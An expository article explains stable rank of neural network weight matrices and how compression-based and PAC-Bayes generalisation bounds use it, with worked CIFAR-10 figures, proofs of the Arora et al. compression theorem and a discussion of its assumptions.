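# Stable rank of neural network weights as a predictor of generalisation: compression-based bounds and their assumptions

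## What is stable rank, and what would it have to predict?

The stable rank of a matrix measures, roughly, in how many directions the matrix acts strongly. Mathematicians introduced it in the 2000s for approximate calculations with very large matrices. Researchers later used it in the theory of neural networks, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Stable rank appears in proved limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Some researchers have also proposed using it to predict that difference, or reducing it during training.

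### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of the images and hold back 10,000. The training error is the fraction of the training images that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the same fraction for the held-back images, and it estimates the probability of a mistake on a new image from the same source. The generalisation error, or generalisation gap, is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data.

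Theorists care about the gap because a limit on it, added to the training error, gives a limit on the test error. The training error can be measured, and training can usually drive it close to zero. A small gap alone doesn't make a classifier good. One that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training and test sets, so its gap is about zero.

If a function is chosen before seeing the data, its training error is an average over independent examples, so with enough examples it will usually be close to the true error rate. But training chooses the function after seeing the data, from an enormous number of candidates, some of which will fit the data by luck. The usual remedy is to fix a set of functions in advance, called the hypothesis class, and prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error that holds for every function in the class at once.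 The bound is weaker for more flexible classes.

One simple version appears in a textbook form that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses. Give every function $h$ in the class a weight $P(h)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every $h$ satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

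If $P(h)$ is the same for every function, the bound reduces to counting parameters. A network with $N$ weights of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $22N$. For a network with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 training images, the square root comes to about 19, which would be an error rate of 1,900%. Theorists call a bound of 100% or more vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. Cutting each weight to a single bit lowers the figure only to about 340%.

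More refined ways of counting have the same problem. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks (described below) with $d$ layers of $h$ units, it grows roughly as $d^2h^2$, the depth times the number of weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, give the resulting limit on the gap as about $\sqrt{d^2h^2/m}$, and point out that it cannot explain why a network with far more weights than training examples generalises.

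### Why counting parameters fails

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made it hard to believe that a better count would fix these bounds. They trained each of several standard image classifiers once on the real CIFAR-10 labels and once on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one. They kept everything else the same, including the settings of the training algorithm. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network trained on them can only guess on new images.

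The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are the results without the usual aids to generalisation (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights):

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
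| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

For the Inception network, the gap is about 14 percentage points on real labels and 90 on random ones. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of training images has the same value in both runs, so if it is valid, it must be at least about 90 points even on real labels. The table also gives more direct evidence against using the number of weights to predict the gap. The network with the fewest weights has the largest gap on real labels, and the two fully connected networks generalise far worse than an Inception network of similar size.

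The same happens with larger images. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted them all, and the generalisation gap widened steadily with the share. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

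*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the idea that training reaches only a small class of simple functions, even if the architecture can represent many more. If training were limited to such a class, it would have failed to fit the random labels. The paper also recalls an old example showing that the number of parameters was never a reliable measure of flexibility. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one adjustable parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite VC dimension.

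Researchers still disagree about how much the experiment overturns. Wilson agrees that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, but denies that anyone needed to rethink generalisation. The weights $P(h)$ in the formula above need not be equal. If they favour functions with short descriptions, the penalty can be small for a network trained on real labels and large for one trained on random labels, and a network that compresses well can be shown to generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such a bound is tight only when functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen $P(h)$, which is an assumption about the world that the theorem does not establish.

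*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the 2021 update by Zhang and his co-authors, argues that a measure that takes the same value on real and randomised data cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Both sides can accept this minimal test. A candidate must therefore depend on something other than the architecture, and the trained weights are the obvious choice.

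### Margins and layers

A classification network outputs a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If a picture of a cat gets 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 3. If a picture of a dog got the same scores, the margin would be −3. The margin loss at level γ is the fraction of examples whose margin is γ or less. At γ = 0 it is the ordinary error rate, and at higher levels it also counts correct predictions with margins of γ or less.

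Margins are useful because an example with a margin above γ keeps its predicted label if every score shifts by less than γ/2. Many bounds therefore use the margin loss on the training data instead of the training error, which gives them a complexity term that shrinks as γ grows. But margins depend on scale. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. A margin is meaningful only relative to how strongly the network magnifies its input, so these bounds also need a measure of the size of the weights.

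The networks in this theory are mostly stacks of rectified linear unit (ReLU) layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix $W$ and then sets every negative entry of the result to zero, though the last layer usually skips the second step.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix $A$ rotates it (possibly with a reflection), stretches it along perpendicular axes, then rotates it again. The stretch factors are the singular values of $A$, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. The spectral norm $\|A\|_2$ is the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which is the most $A$ can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}$.

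The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a matrix, it is the spectral norm. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, which never moves two vectors further apart, so a ReLU layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For a whole network, it is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, as Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) note in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*.

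### Stable rank

The stable rank of a matrix $A$ other than zero is

$$\mathrm{sr}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2} = \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The largest singular value contributes 1 to this sum, and each of the others contributes a fraction that depends on its size. A direction whose singular value is tiny compared with the largest therefore adds almost nothing to the stable rank, although it adds 1 to the ordinary rank.

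As a running example, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with one diagonal entry of 10 and one hundred diagonal entries of 1. These entries are all positive, so they are also the singular values of $D$, and its rank is 101. The squared Frobenius norm is $100 + 100 = 200$ and the squared spectral norm is 100, so the stable rank is 2.

We can interpret $D$'s stable rank of 2 by looking at how much $D$ stretches a random unit vector. The squared length of the output averages $200/101$, just under 2, so the typical stretch is about 1.4, compared with 10 in the direction $D$ stretches most. For any matrix with $n$ columns, the stable rank is $n$ times the average squared stretch divided by the largest squared stretch. A low stable rank means that the matrix stretches a few directions far more than a typical one.

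Stable rank comes from *Sampling from large matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008), which called it the "numerical rank". Rudelson and Vershynin wanted to approximate a matrix too big for a computer's memory from a random sample of its rows. They proved that, for a matrix of stable rank $r$, a sample of order $r\log r$ rows is enough for a fixed accuracy, whatever the size of the matrix. Joel Tropp's textbook, *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), uses the name "stable rank".

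The stable rank of a non-zero matrix lies between 1 and its rank, because the largest singular value adds exactly 1 to the sum $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ and every other non-zero one adds at most 1. It equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are the same, as in a rotation. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant $c$ leaves the stable rank unchanged, because both squared norms are multiplied by $c^2$.

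The word "stable" refers to small changes. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a single entry of 10 in one corner and zeros everywhere else. Its rank is 1. Put 0.001 in each of the other 999 places on the diagonal, and the rank jumps to 1,000, while the stable rank goes from 1 to about 1.00001. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, prove a general guarantee. If $E$ is a change of rank $k$, and $\varepsilon = \|E\|_2/\|A\|_2$ is less than 1, then

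$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{sr}(A)}-\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{sr}(A+E)} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{sr}(A)}+\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{k}$ matters because many small changes can add up. If the 999 new entries had been 1 instead of 0.001, each would still be only a tenth of the largest, but the stable rank would have risen to about 11.

In other respects stable rank does not behave like rank. Deleting a row or column never raises a matrix's rank, but it can raise the stable rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba show with a matrix much like $D$. Deleting the row and column of $D$ that contain the 10 leaves the 100 × 100 identity matrix, so the rank falls from 101 to 100 while the stable rank rises from 2 to 100. Stable rank can also be low because one singular value is large, even if the others are not small. Raising the 10 in $D$ to 100 lowers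 the stable rank to 1.01 without shrinking any entry.

Different weights can produce the same function in a neural network, and their stable ranks can differ. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing another by it changes neither the output nor the stable ranks, a fact that Neyshabur and colleagues use in their proof. Rescaling a single unit also preserves the output, but it can change the stable rank. Suppose that $D$ is the first weight matrix of a ReLU network. Dividing the row that contains the 10 by ten, and multiplying the matching column of the next matrix by ten, leaves the output the same on every input. But the first layer becomes the identity matrix, and its stable rank rises from 2 to 101. So stable rank is a property of the weights, and only indirectly of the function that they compute. Any link between stable rank and generalisation must depend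 partly on the kind of weights that training tends to produce.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

**Stable rank helps to bound the generalisation error.** This claim can be settled by proof. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound in which the gap depends on the sum of the layers' stable ranks, multiplied by the product of their squared spectral norms and divided by $\gamma^2 m$, with further factors for the depth and width. Arora and colleagues call that sum "a natural measure of their true parameter count". In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) proved bounds that improve when the weight matrices are close to low rank, although they measure this with a quantity related to stable rank. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still treats the margin and the product of spectral norms as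 basic ingredients. But a theorem of this kind gives only an upper limit, and a correct bound can be vacuous, so the limit has to be calculated for an actual network to see whether it is informative.

Testing whether stable rank orders networks by how well they generalise requires training many networks in different ways and measuring whether their stable ranks and generalisation gaps rise and fall together. Proving a bound is not enough, because upper limits of 5,000% and 500% on two networks' gaps do not determine which gap is larger. A measure that appears only in vacuous bounds might still order networks correctly, which would make it useful for comparing them even though it guaranteed nothing. Such a measure should at least pass the random-label test, and the rescaling of single units is a reason for caution when comparing networks from very different training procedures.

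**Lowering stable rank improves generalisation.** Testing this causal claim requires lowering the stable rank during training, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and checking whether the generalisation gap shrinks. A correlation would not be enough, because another factor, such as random labels, might increase both the stable rank and the gap. Lowering the stable rank by other means would then not necessarily reduce the gap.

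The literature sometimes treats one of these claims as if it were another. Introducing the uses of stable rank, Ipsen and Saibaba give the expression from the bound and then write that "as a consequence" decreasing the stable ranks can decrease the generalisation error. But the bound implies only that the upper limit on the error falls, provided that the spectral norms and margins stay the same. For the effect on the error itself, they cite *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2020), where the reasoning is more careful. Sanyal and colleagues concede that the bounds typically have "minimal practical utility", take from them only the suggestion that controlling spectral norm and stable rank together might help, and test it by training networks with a constraint on both.

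## Why does a network that can be compressed generalise?

Neyshabur and colleagues used a method called PAC-Bayes (explained below) to prove their stable-rank bound on the generalisation gap. Arora and colleagues found a shorter proof based on counting. There are too many possible networks with millions of weights for counting them to give a useful bound. But suppose that a much smaller network, with a few hundred rounded parameters, gives nearly the same outputs as the trained network on the training images. There are comparatively few networks that small, so it is unlikely that any of them fits 50,000 training images by luck. The small network should therefore do about as well on new images, though the guarantee doesn't cover the original network.

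### The theorem

Write $f(x)[y]$ for the score that a classifier $f$ gives to class $y$ on input $x$, and $S$ for the training set of $m$ examples. Let $G$ be a family of classifiers $g_A$, one for each setting $A$ of some parameters. Arora and colleagues call $f$ $(\gamma,S)$-compressible via $G$ if there is a setting $A$ such that

$$|f(x)[y]-g_A(x)[y]|\le\gamma \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } S \text{ and every class } y.$$

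The condition concerns only the training inputs, so the two networks may disagree on any other input. The setting $A$ only has to exist, and there need not be an efficient way to find it.

Now suppose that $A$ consists of $q$ parameters, each of which can take at most $r$ values. Theorem 2.1 of the paper states that if the trained classifier $f$ is $(\gamma,S)$-compressible via this family, then with high probability over the draw of the training set there is a setting $A$ with

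$$L_0(g_A)-\hat L_\gamma(f)\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{m}}.$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant, $L_0(g_A)$ is the probability that the compressed network misclassifies a new example, and $\hat L_\gamma(f)$ is the original network's margin loss on the training set.

### The proof

Start with a single classifier $g$, chosen before seeing the data. Its training error $\hat L_0(g)$ is the average of $m$ independent values, each of which is 1 (a mistake) with probability $L_0(g)$ and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can fall below its expected value:

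$$\Pr\left[L_0(g)-\hat L_0(g)\ge\tau\right]\le e^{-2\tau^2m}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the chance that the training error is at least one percentage point below the true error is at most $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. The same inequality justifies the use of a test set. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses it to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds the error on $m$ fresh examples by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 1.5 percentage points.

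The compressed network is not chosen before seeing the data, so the inequality has to hold for every candidate at once. There are at most $r^q$ candidates. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any candidate's training error is too optimistic by τ or more is at most $r^q e^{-2\tau^2m}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for τ gives an explicit form of the theorem's square-root term. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g_A$ in the family satisfies

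$$L_0(g_A)\;\le\;\hat L_0(g_A)+\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With $q=500$ and $r=256$, the family has about $10^{1204}$ members. But the chance of a lucky fit shrinks exponentially with $m$, so the bound contains only the logarithm of that number.

The last step bounds the compressed network's training error by a quantity measured on the original. If the original has a margin above γ on a training example, and the compressed network's scores on that example are close enough to the original's, then the compressed network also classifies it correctly. Hence $\hat L_0(g_A)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)$, and the theorem follows.

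The published proof has a small error in this step. It allows every score to change by γ, but the correct class's score can fall by γ while another class's rises by γ, so the margin can shrink by 2γ. For example, the picture of a cat that scores 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog" has a margin of 3. If γ is 2, the compressed scores can be 5 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", since both are within 2 of the originals, and the compressed network then classifies the picture as a dog. Requiring the scores to agree within γ/2 fixes the proof and changes only constants. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019), which adapts the theorem to deliberately perturbed inputs, avoids the problem by limiting the change in one number per labelled example instead of the change in each score.

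Anyone who has the compressed network can measure its training error directly, without the margin step. The margin step matters because it derives the compressed network's low training error from properties of the original. If the compression fails on a fraction ζ of the training examples, the bound still holds but grows by ζ.

### How small is small enough?

For $m=50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and $r=256$, the explicit form gives the following limits on the gap, with $\delta=0.01$:

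| Parameters $q$ | Size of the description | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 180 bytes | 0.10 |
| 500 | 500 bytes | 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 5 kB | 0.53 |
| 18,000 | 18 kB | 1.00 |
| 1,649,402 (the small Inception network) | 1.6 MB | 9.6 |

The bound is vacuous unless the whole classifier can be described in about 18 kilobytes, which is about 18,000 parameters if each has 256 possible values and so takes one byte. The small Inception network would have to be compressed about 90-fold to reach that size, and 9,000-fold to give a bound of 10 percentage points.

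The theorem passes the random-label test. A small network that fitted 50,000 random labels would have a gap of 0.9. By the formula, a family fixed in advance is very unlikely to contain such a network unless the network has at least 14,600 one-byte parameters. So networks that memorise random labels can't be very compressible. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result, that the more a training procedure overfits on average, the more bits it takes to describe the networks it produces.

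### What happens to the hypothesis class

Arora and colleagues present the framework as a step away from uniform convergence, meaning bounds that hold for a whole class at once. They write that they have "no hypothesis class, only a single neural net", which is true of the original network. The proof does not depend on where $f$ came from, and one can choose $f$, the margin γ and the compression method after seeing the data.

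But the union bound still runs over the class of $r^q$ small networks. Theorem 2.1 therefore contains a uniform convergence bound for them (in the one direction that matters), as Arora and colleagues acknowledge in the same remark. Switching to this class may still be valuable. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed examples in which uniform convergence gives a nearly vacuous bound even for the class of networks that training produces, all of which generalise well. Their result concerns classes that contain the trained networks, so it does not rule out a good bound for a class of simpler substitutes.

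Four things must therefore be fixed before anyone looks at the data: the number of parameters, the values each may take, the rule that turns parameter values into a classifier, and any helper string (explained below). Suppose someone keeps 500 of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 weights, rounds them to one byte each and sets the rest to zero. The 500 values take 4,000 bits. The rule also depends on the positions of those weights, which are easy to overlook. Training determined which weights to keep, so the description must include their positions, and these take about 6,560 more bits. Counting them raises the limit on the gap from 0.17 to 0.27.

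In practice nobody knows in advance how far a network will compress, so $q$ depends on the trained network and the bound must hold for every $q$ at once. If each size $q$ has a failure probability of $\delta/(q(q+1))$, these add up to δ over all $q\ge1$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $q=500$ this adds $\ln(500\times501)\approx12.4$ to a numerator of about 2,777, which raises the limit from 0.1667 to 0.1670. Zhou and colleagues suggest a simpler choice, equal failure probabilities for every length up to $2^{72}$ bits, which adds about 50 to the numerator.

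The argument is slightly more complicated when the family of small networks depends on quantities measured on the training set, as it does in some later bounds. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much this loosens the bound. Its analysis uses $2d+1$ such quantities for a fully connected network with $d$ layers, rounds each one up to a whole number between 1 and $m$, and takes a union bound over all $m^{2d+1}$ combinations. For five layers and $m=50{,}000$ examples, this adds $11\ln 50{,}000\approx119$. The rounding can loosen the result more than the union bound does, since in the worst case it multiplies the logarithm of the family's size by 256, a constant that the final formula does not show. Rounding to a finer grid would shrink that factor and add only a little to the union bound.

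### The helper string

In a second version of the definition, the family of small networks may depend on a string $s$, usually a long list of random numbers, chosen without looking at the training data. For any given $s$ the family still has at most $r^q$ members, so the same proof works however long $s$ is.

The simplest example of a helper string is the network's random initial weights. The parameters then only need to encode how much training changed each weight, which may take fewer bits than encoding the weights themselves.

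The string must not depend on the training data. Otherwise it could list the 50,000 training labels, and a classifier with no parameters could look up the answer for each training image and guess on all others. The formula would then put the classifier's generalisation gap below one percentage point, when the true gap would be about 90.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the same freedom on a much larger scale to bound the error of language models that grade text. It keeps a large pretrained model frozen and trains only an adaptor, a small set of additional parameters. The frozen model is part of a decoder that does not depend on the sample, so only the size of the compressed adaptor counts towards the bound. The bound is valid only if the examples used to compute it were not used to train the frozen model.

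### A linear classifier with a margin

Arora and colleagues illustrate the method, and the value of a helper string, with a simple linear classifier. Let $c$ be a unit vector with $h$ entries. The classifier assigns an input $x$, also of length 1, to class $+1$ or $-1$ by the sign of $c\cdot x$. Suppose that it has margin γ on the training set, meaning that $y\,(c\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ for every training input $x$ with label $y$. Adding independent random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every entry of $c$ changes the output by a random amount whose variance is also $\sigma^2$, however large $h$ is. Noise with $\sigma$ much smaller than γ therefore rarely changes the prediction for a training input, and this tolerance makes compression possible.

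Without a helper string, the compression keeps each entry $c_i$ at random with probability $p_i=\min(1,\,8c_i^2/\gamma^2)$. It divides the entries it keeps by $p_i$, to make up for those it drops, and sets the rest to zero. If $c$ has a million entries of 0.001 each and γ is 0.1, then $p_i$ is 0.0008, and about 800 entries survive, each with the value 1.25. In general, the expected number of survivors is at most $8/\gamma^2$, whatever the value of $h$. For any fixed input, the expected output is still $c\cdot x$, and its variance is at most $\gamma^2/8$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the output changes by γ or more with probability at most 1/8.

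A failure rate of one in eight is too high for a training set of 50,000 examples. The trouble comes from inputs that lie mostly along one coordinate. If that coordinate happens to survive, the compressed classifier multiplies it by 1.25 where the original multiplied it by 0.001, and the sign of the output may change. Pushing the failure probability down to η takes about $2/(\eta\gamma^2)$ survivors. For $\eta=1/50{,}000$ that would be ten million, which is more entries than the vector has. So Arora and colleagues accept failures on a fraction η of the training examples and add η to the bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total is

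$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta\gamma^2m}},$$

and choosing $\eta=(1/\gamma^2m)^{1/3}$ to balance the two terms gives a bound of order $(1/\gamma^2m)^{1/3}$.

A helper string removes the problem. Before seeing the data, draw $k$ random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, each with $h$ independent Gaussian entries. Then store the $k$ numbers $z_i=v_i\cdot c$, rounded, and classify with

$$\hat c=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k z_iv_i.$$

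On an input $x$ the output is the average of the $k$ products $(v_i\cdot c)(v_i\cdot x)$, each of which has expected value $c\cdot x$. Every random vector mixes all the coordinates, so no input has an unusually high chance of error, and the probability of an error of γ falls exponentially with $k$. Taking $k=16\ln(1/\eta)/\gamma^2$ is enough. Lowering η to $1/m$ now increases $k$ by only a factor of $\ln m$, and the bound improves to order $\sqrt{1/\gamma^2m}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. With a hundred times more data, this bound shrinks tenfold, while the bound without a helper string shrinks less than fivefold.

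Compression here means that, given the random vectors, $k$ numbers determine $\hat c$. Only those numbers count, even though $\hat c$ typically has a million non-zero entries, just like $c$. The better rate does not guarantee a useful result. For $\gamma=0.1$ and 50,000 examples, $k$ is about 17,300, and even at one byte per number the limit on the gap is 0.98. Grønlund and colleagues describe a more compact version, which rounds the projected numbers at random so that each takes only a constant number of bits. With it they recover the strongest known bound for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to have large margins.

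### Description length and PAC-Bayes

The counting argument is much older than its application to deep networks. Blumer and colleagues gave an early version in *Occam's razor* (1987), which showed that a method that efficiently finds nearly the shortest rule consistent with any observations also learns efficiently. The principle of minimum description length, from the same period, similarly favours the explanation that gives the shortest description of the data. A compressed network can be described in $q\log_2 r$ bits. The explicit bound is a special case of the weighted formula that Wilson uses, where each of the $r^q$ small networks has weight $P=r^{-q}$ and so $\ln(1/P)=q\ln r$.

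Messages can have different lengths. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, and Kraft's inequality states that the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the codewords is at most 1, so these values are valid weights. Conversely, as *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) points out, any set of weights $P$ corresponds to a code that uses $\log_2(1/P(h))$ bits for $h$. Choosing a code before seeing the data is therefore equivalent to deciding in advance how plausible each network is.

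Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that proofs of generalisation for simple classifiers rely on there being few short descriptions, and so few candidates to search, rather than on simplicity itself. He imagines numbering all possible rules and allowing only those whose numbers are $p^{p^p}$ for a prime $p$ no larger than the number of examples. With 50,000 examples there are about 5,000 such rules. Most are immensely long and complicated, but the union bound over them adds only about 8.5 to the numerator, against 2,773 for 500 one-byte parameters. His mathematics seems right. "Compressible" in Theorem 2.1 just means "close to a member of a short list drawn up in advance". The claim that training on real data tends to find networks near such a list is a separate, empirical one.

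PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the weighted formula to randomised classifiers, which draw a fresh classifier from a distribution $Q$ for each prediction. The weights $P$, called the prior, must still be independent of the data. The bound replaces $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one classifier $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the result is essentially the Occam bound.

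The bound is tighter when many neighbouring networks work equally well, because there is then no need to specify exactly one. Suppose that each of 500 parameters has 256 possible values, all equally likely under $P$, but that any of 16 adjacent values would do. Drawing at random from the 16 reduces the bits counted per parameter from eight to four. With the same square-root formula, the limit on the gap would fall from 0.17 to about 0.12. However, the guarantee covers only the randomised network. Arora and colleagues note the similarity with their own theorem, which covers the compressed network, and describe their framework as perhaps a more explicit and intuitive form of PAC-Bayes.

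### Sample compression is something else

Learning theory also uses "compression" in an older sense. Sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986, shortens the list of training examples instead of the list of parameters. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, illustrate it with a learner that draws the smallest upright rectangle around all the positive examples in a plane. At most four of these examples, one for each side, determine the rectangle, so they are enough to reconstruct it and recover the label of every other training example.

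The proof of generalisation resembles the one above, but it doesn't need a list of classifiers fixed in advance. For any $k$ positions in the training set, say the 3rd, 17th, 250th and 4,000th, the classifier built from the examples there does not depend on the remaining $m-k$ examples, which therefore serve as a test set for it. A union bound over the possible choices of positions completes the argument. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) bounds the complexity of such a scheme by $k\ln(2m)$. With 50,000 examples, that is about 11.5 per retained example, roughly twice the complexity of a one-byte parameter.

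Only the rule for rebuilding a classifier from examples must be fixed in advance. The classifiers may come from an infinite set, such as all thresholds on the real line, which no finite list of messages can cover. Cai and colleagues describe ordinary Occam bounds as the special case that retains no examples and sends the whole description as extra bits. For linear classifiers with a margin $\gamma$, though, the two kinds of compression lead to similar sizes, and some margin-based learners need to retain only on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples, whatever the dimension.

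The converse question, whether every learnable class has a small compression scheme, stayed open for decades. In 2016 Moran and Yehudayoff proved that a class of VC dimension $d$ has a scheme whose size depends only on $d$, though exponentially. Cai and colleagues reduced this to order $d^2\log^2 d$ examples, with a proof that a group of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found autonomously. The result has no direct use for deep networks, because their VC dimension grows with the number of weights times the depth, so a scheme of that size would retain far more examples than any training set contains.

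## How does stable rank enter the bound?

The linear classifier with a large margin could be compressed because it tolerated errors in its weights. A deep network can be compressed in the same way, one weight matrix at a time. To prove the stable-rank bound, Arora and colleagues remove the directions in which each layer acts weakly, check that the outputs move by no more than the margin, and count the remaining parameters.

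### Dropping the small singular values

Pick a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Let $\hat A$ be the matrix $A$ with every singular value below $t\|A\|_2$ set to zero. Then

$$\|\hat A-A\|_2\le t\,\|A\|_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{rank}(\hat A)\le\frac{\mathrm{sr}(A)}{t^2}.$$

The first inequality holds because the singular values of $\hat A-A$ are the ones dropped from $A$, all of which are below $t\|A\|_2$. For the second, suppose $k$ singular values remain. Each is at least $t\|A\|_2$, so their squares add up to at least $k\,t^2\|A\|_2^2$. That sum can't exceed $\|A\|_F^2$, the sum of all the squares. Dividing by $t^2\|A\|_2^2$ gives the limit on $k$.

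The matrix $D$ from earlier has one singular value of 10, a hundred of 1 and a stable rank of 2. At $t=0.2$ the cut-off is 2, so only the singular value of 10 is kept. The lemma's upper limit is $2/0.04=50$, which is far from tight here. At $t=0.05$ the cut-off is 0.5 and all 101 are kept, against a limit of 800. The number of directions worth keeping therefore depends on how much error is acceptable, and the stable rank alone doesn't determine it.

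Low rank saves storage because an $h\times h$ matrix of rank $k$ is the product of an $h\times k$ matrix and a $k\times h$ matrix. The two factors have $2hk$ entries in total, compared with $h^2$ in the original, so this saves storage only if $k<h/2$. A rotated copy of $D$ has the same singular values but generally no zero entries. Truncating it at $t=0.2$ replaces 10,201 numbers with 202.

### Following the error through the layers

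Truncating a layer changes its output, and the later layers can magnify the change. Let $B$ be the length of the longest input and $\Pi=\prod_i\|A_i\|_2$ the product of the spectral norms of the $d$ layers. The perturbation lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues limits the total damage. If each $A_i$ changes by a matrix $U_i$ with $\|U_i\|_2\le\|A_i\|_2/d$, then the output vector moves by at most

$$e\,B\,\Pi\,\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|A_i\|_2}.$$

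The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance between the vectors that the original and the changed network compute at layer $i$. ReLU can't increase this distance. The changed layer $i+1$ then multiplies it by at most $\|A_{i+1}\|_2+\|U_{i+1}\|_2$, which is at most $(1+1/d)\|A_{i+1}\|_2$. The layer also adds a new error, because $U_{i+1}$ acts on the original vector. That vector has length at most $B\|A_1\|_2\cdots\|A_i\|_2$, so the new error is at most $\|U_{i+1}\|_2$ times this bound. The change $U_i$ in any one layer therefore adds at most $B\|U_i\|_2$ times the spectral norms of all the other layers to the output error, up to the accumulated factors of $1+1/d$. Those factors multiply to at most $(1+1/d)^d$, which is less than $e$.

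With truncation, each of the $d$ terms in the sum is at most $t$, so the output moves by at most $e\,d\,t\,B\,\Pi$. Setting this equal to the margin γ gives the threshold in the appendix of Arora and colleagues:

$$t=\frac{\gamma}{e\,d\,B\,\Pi}.$$

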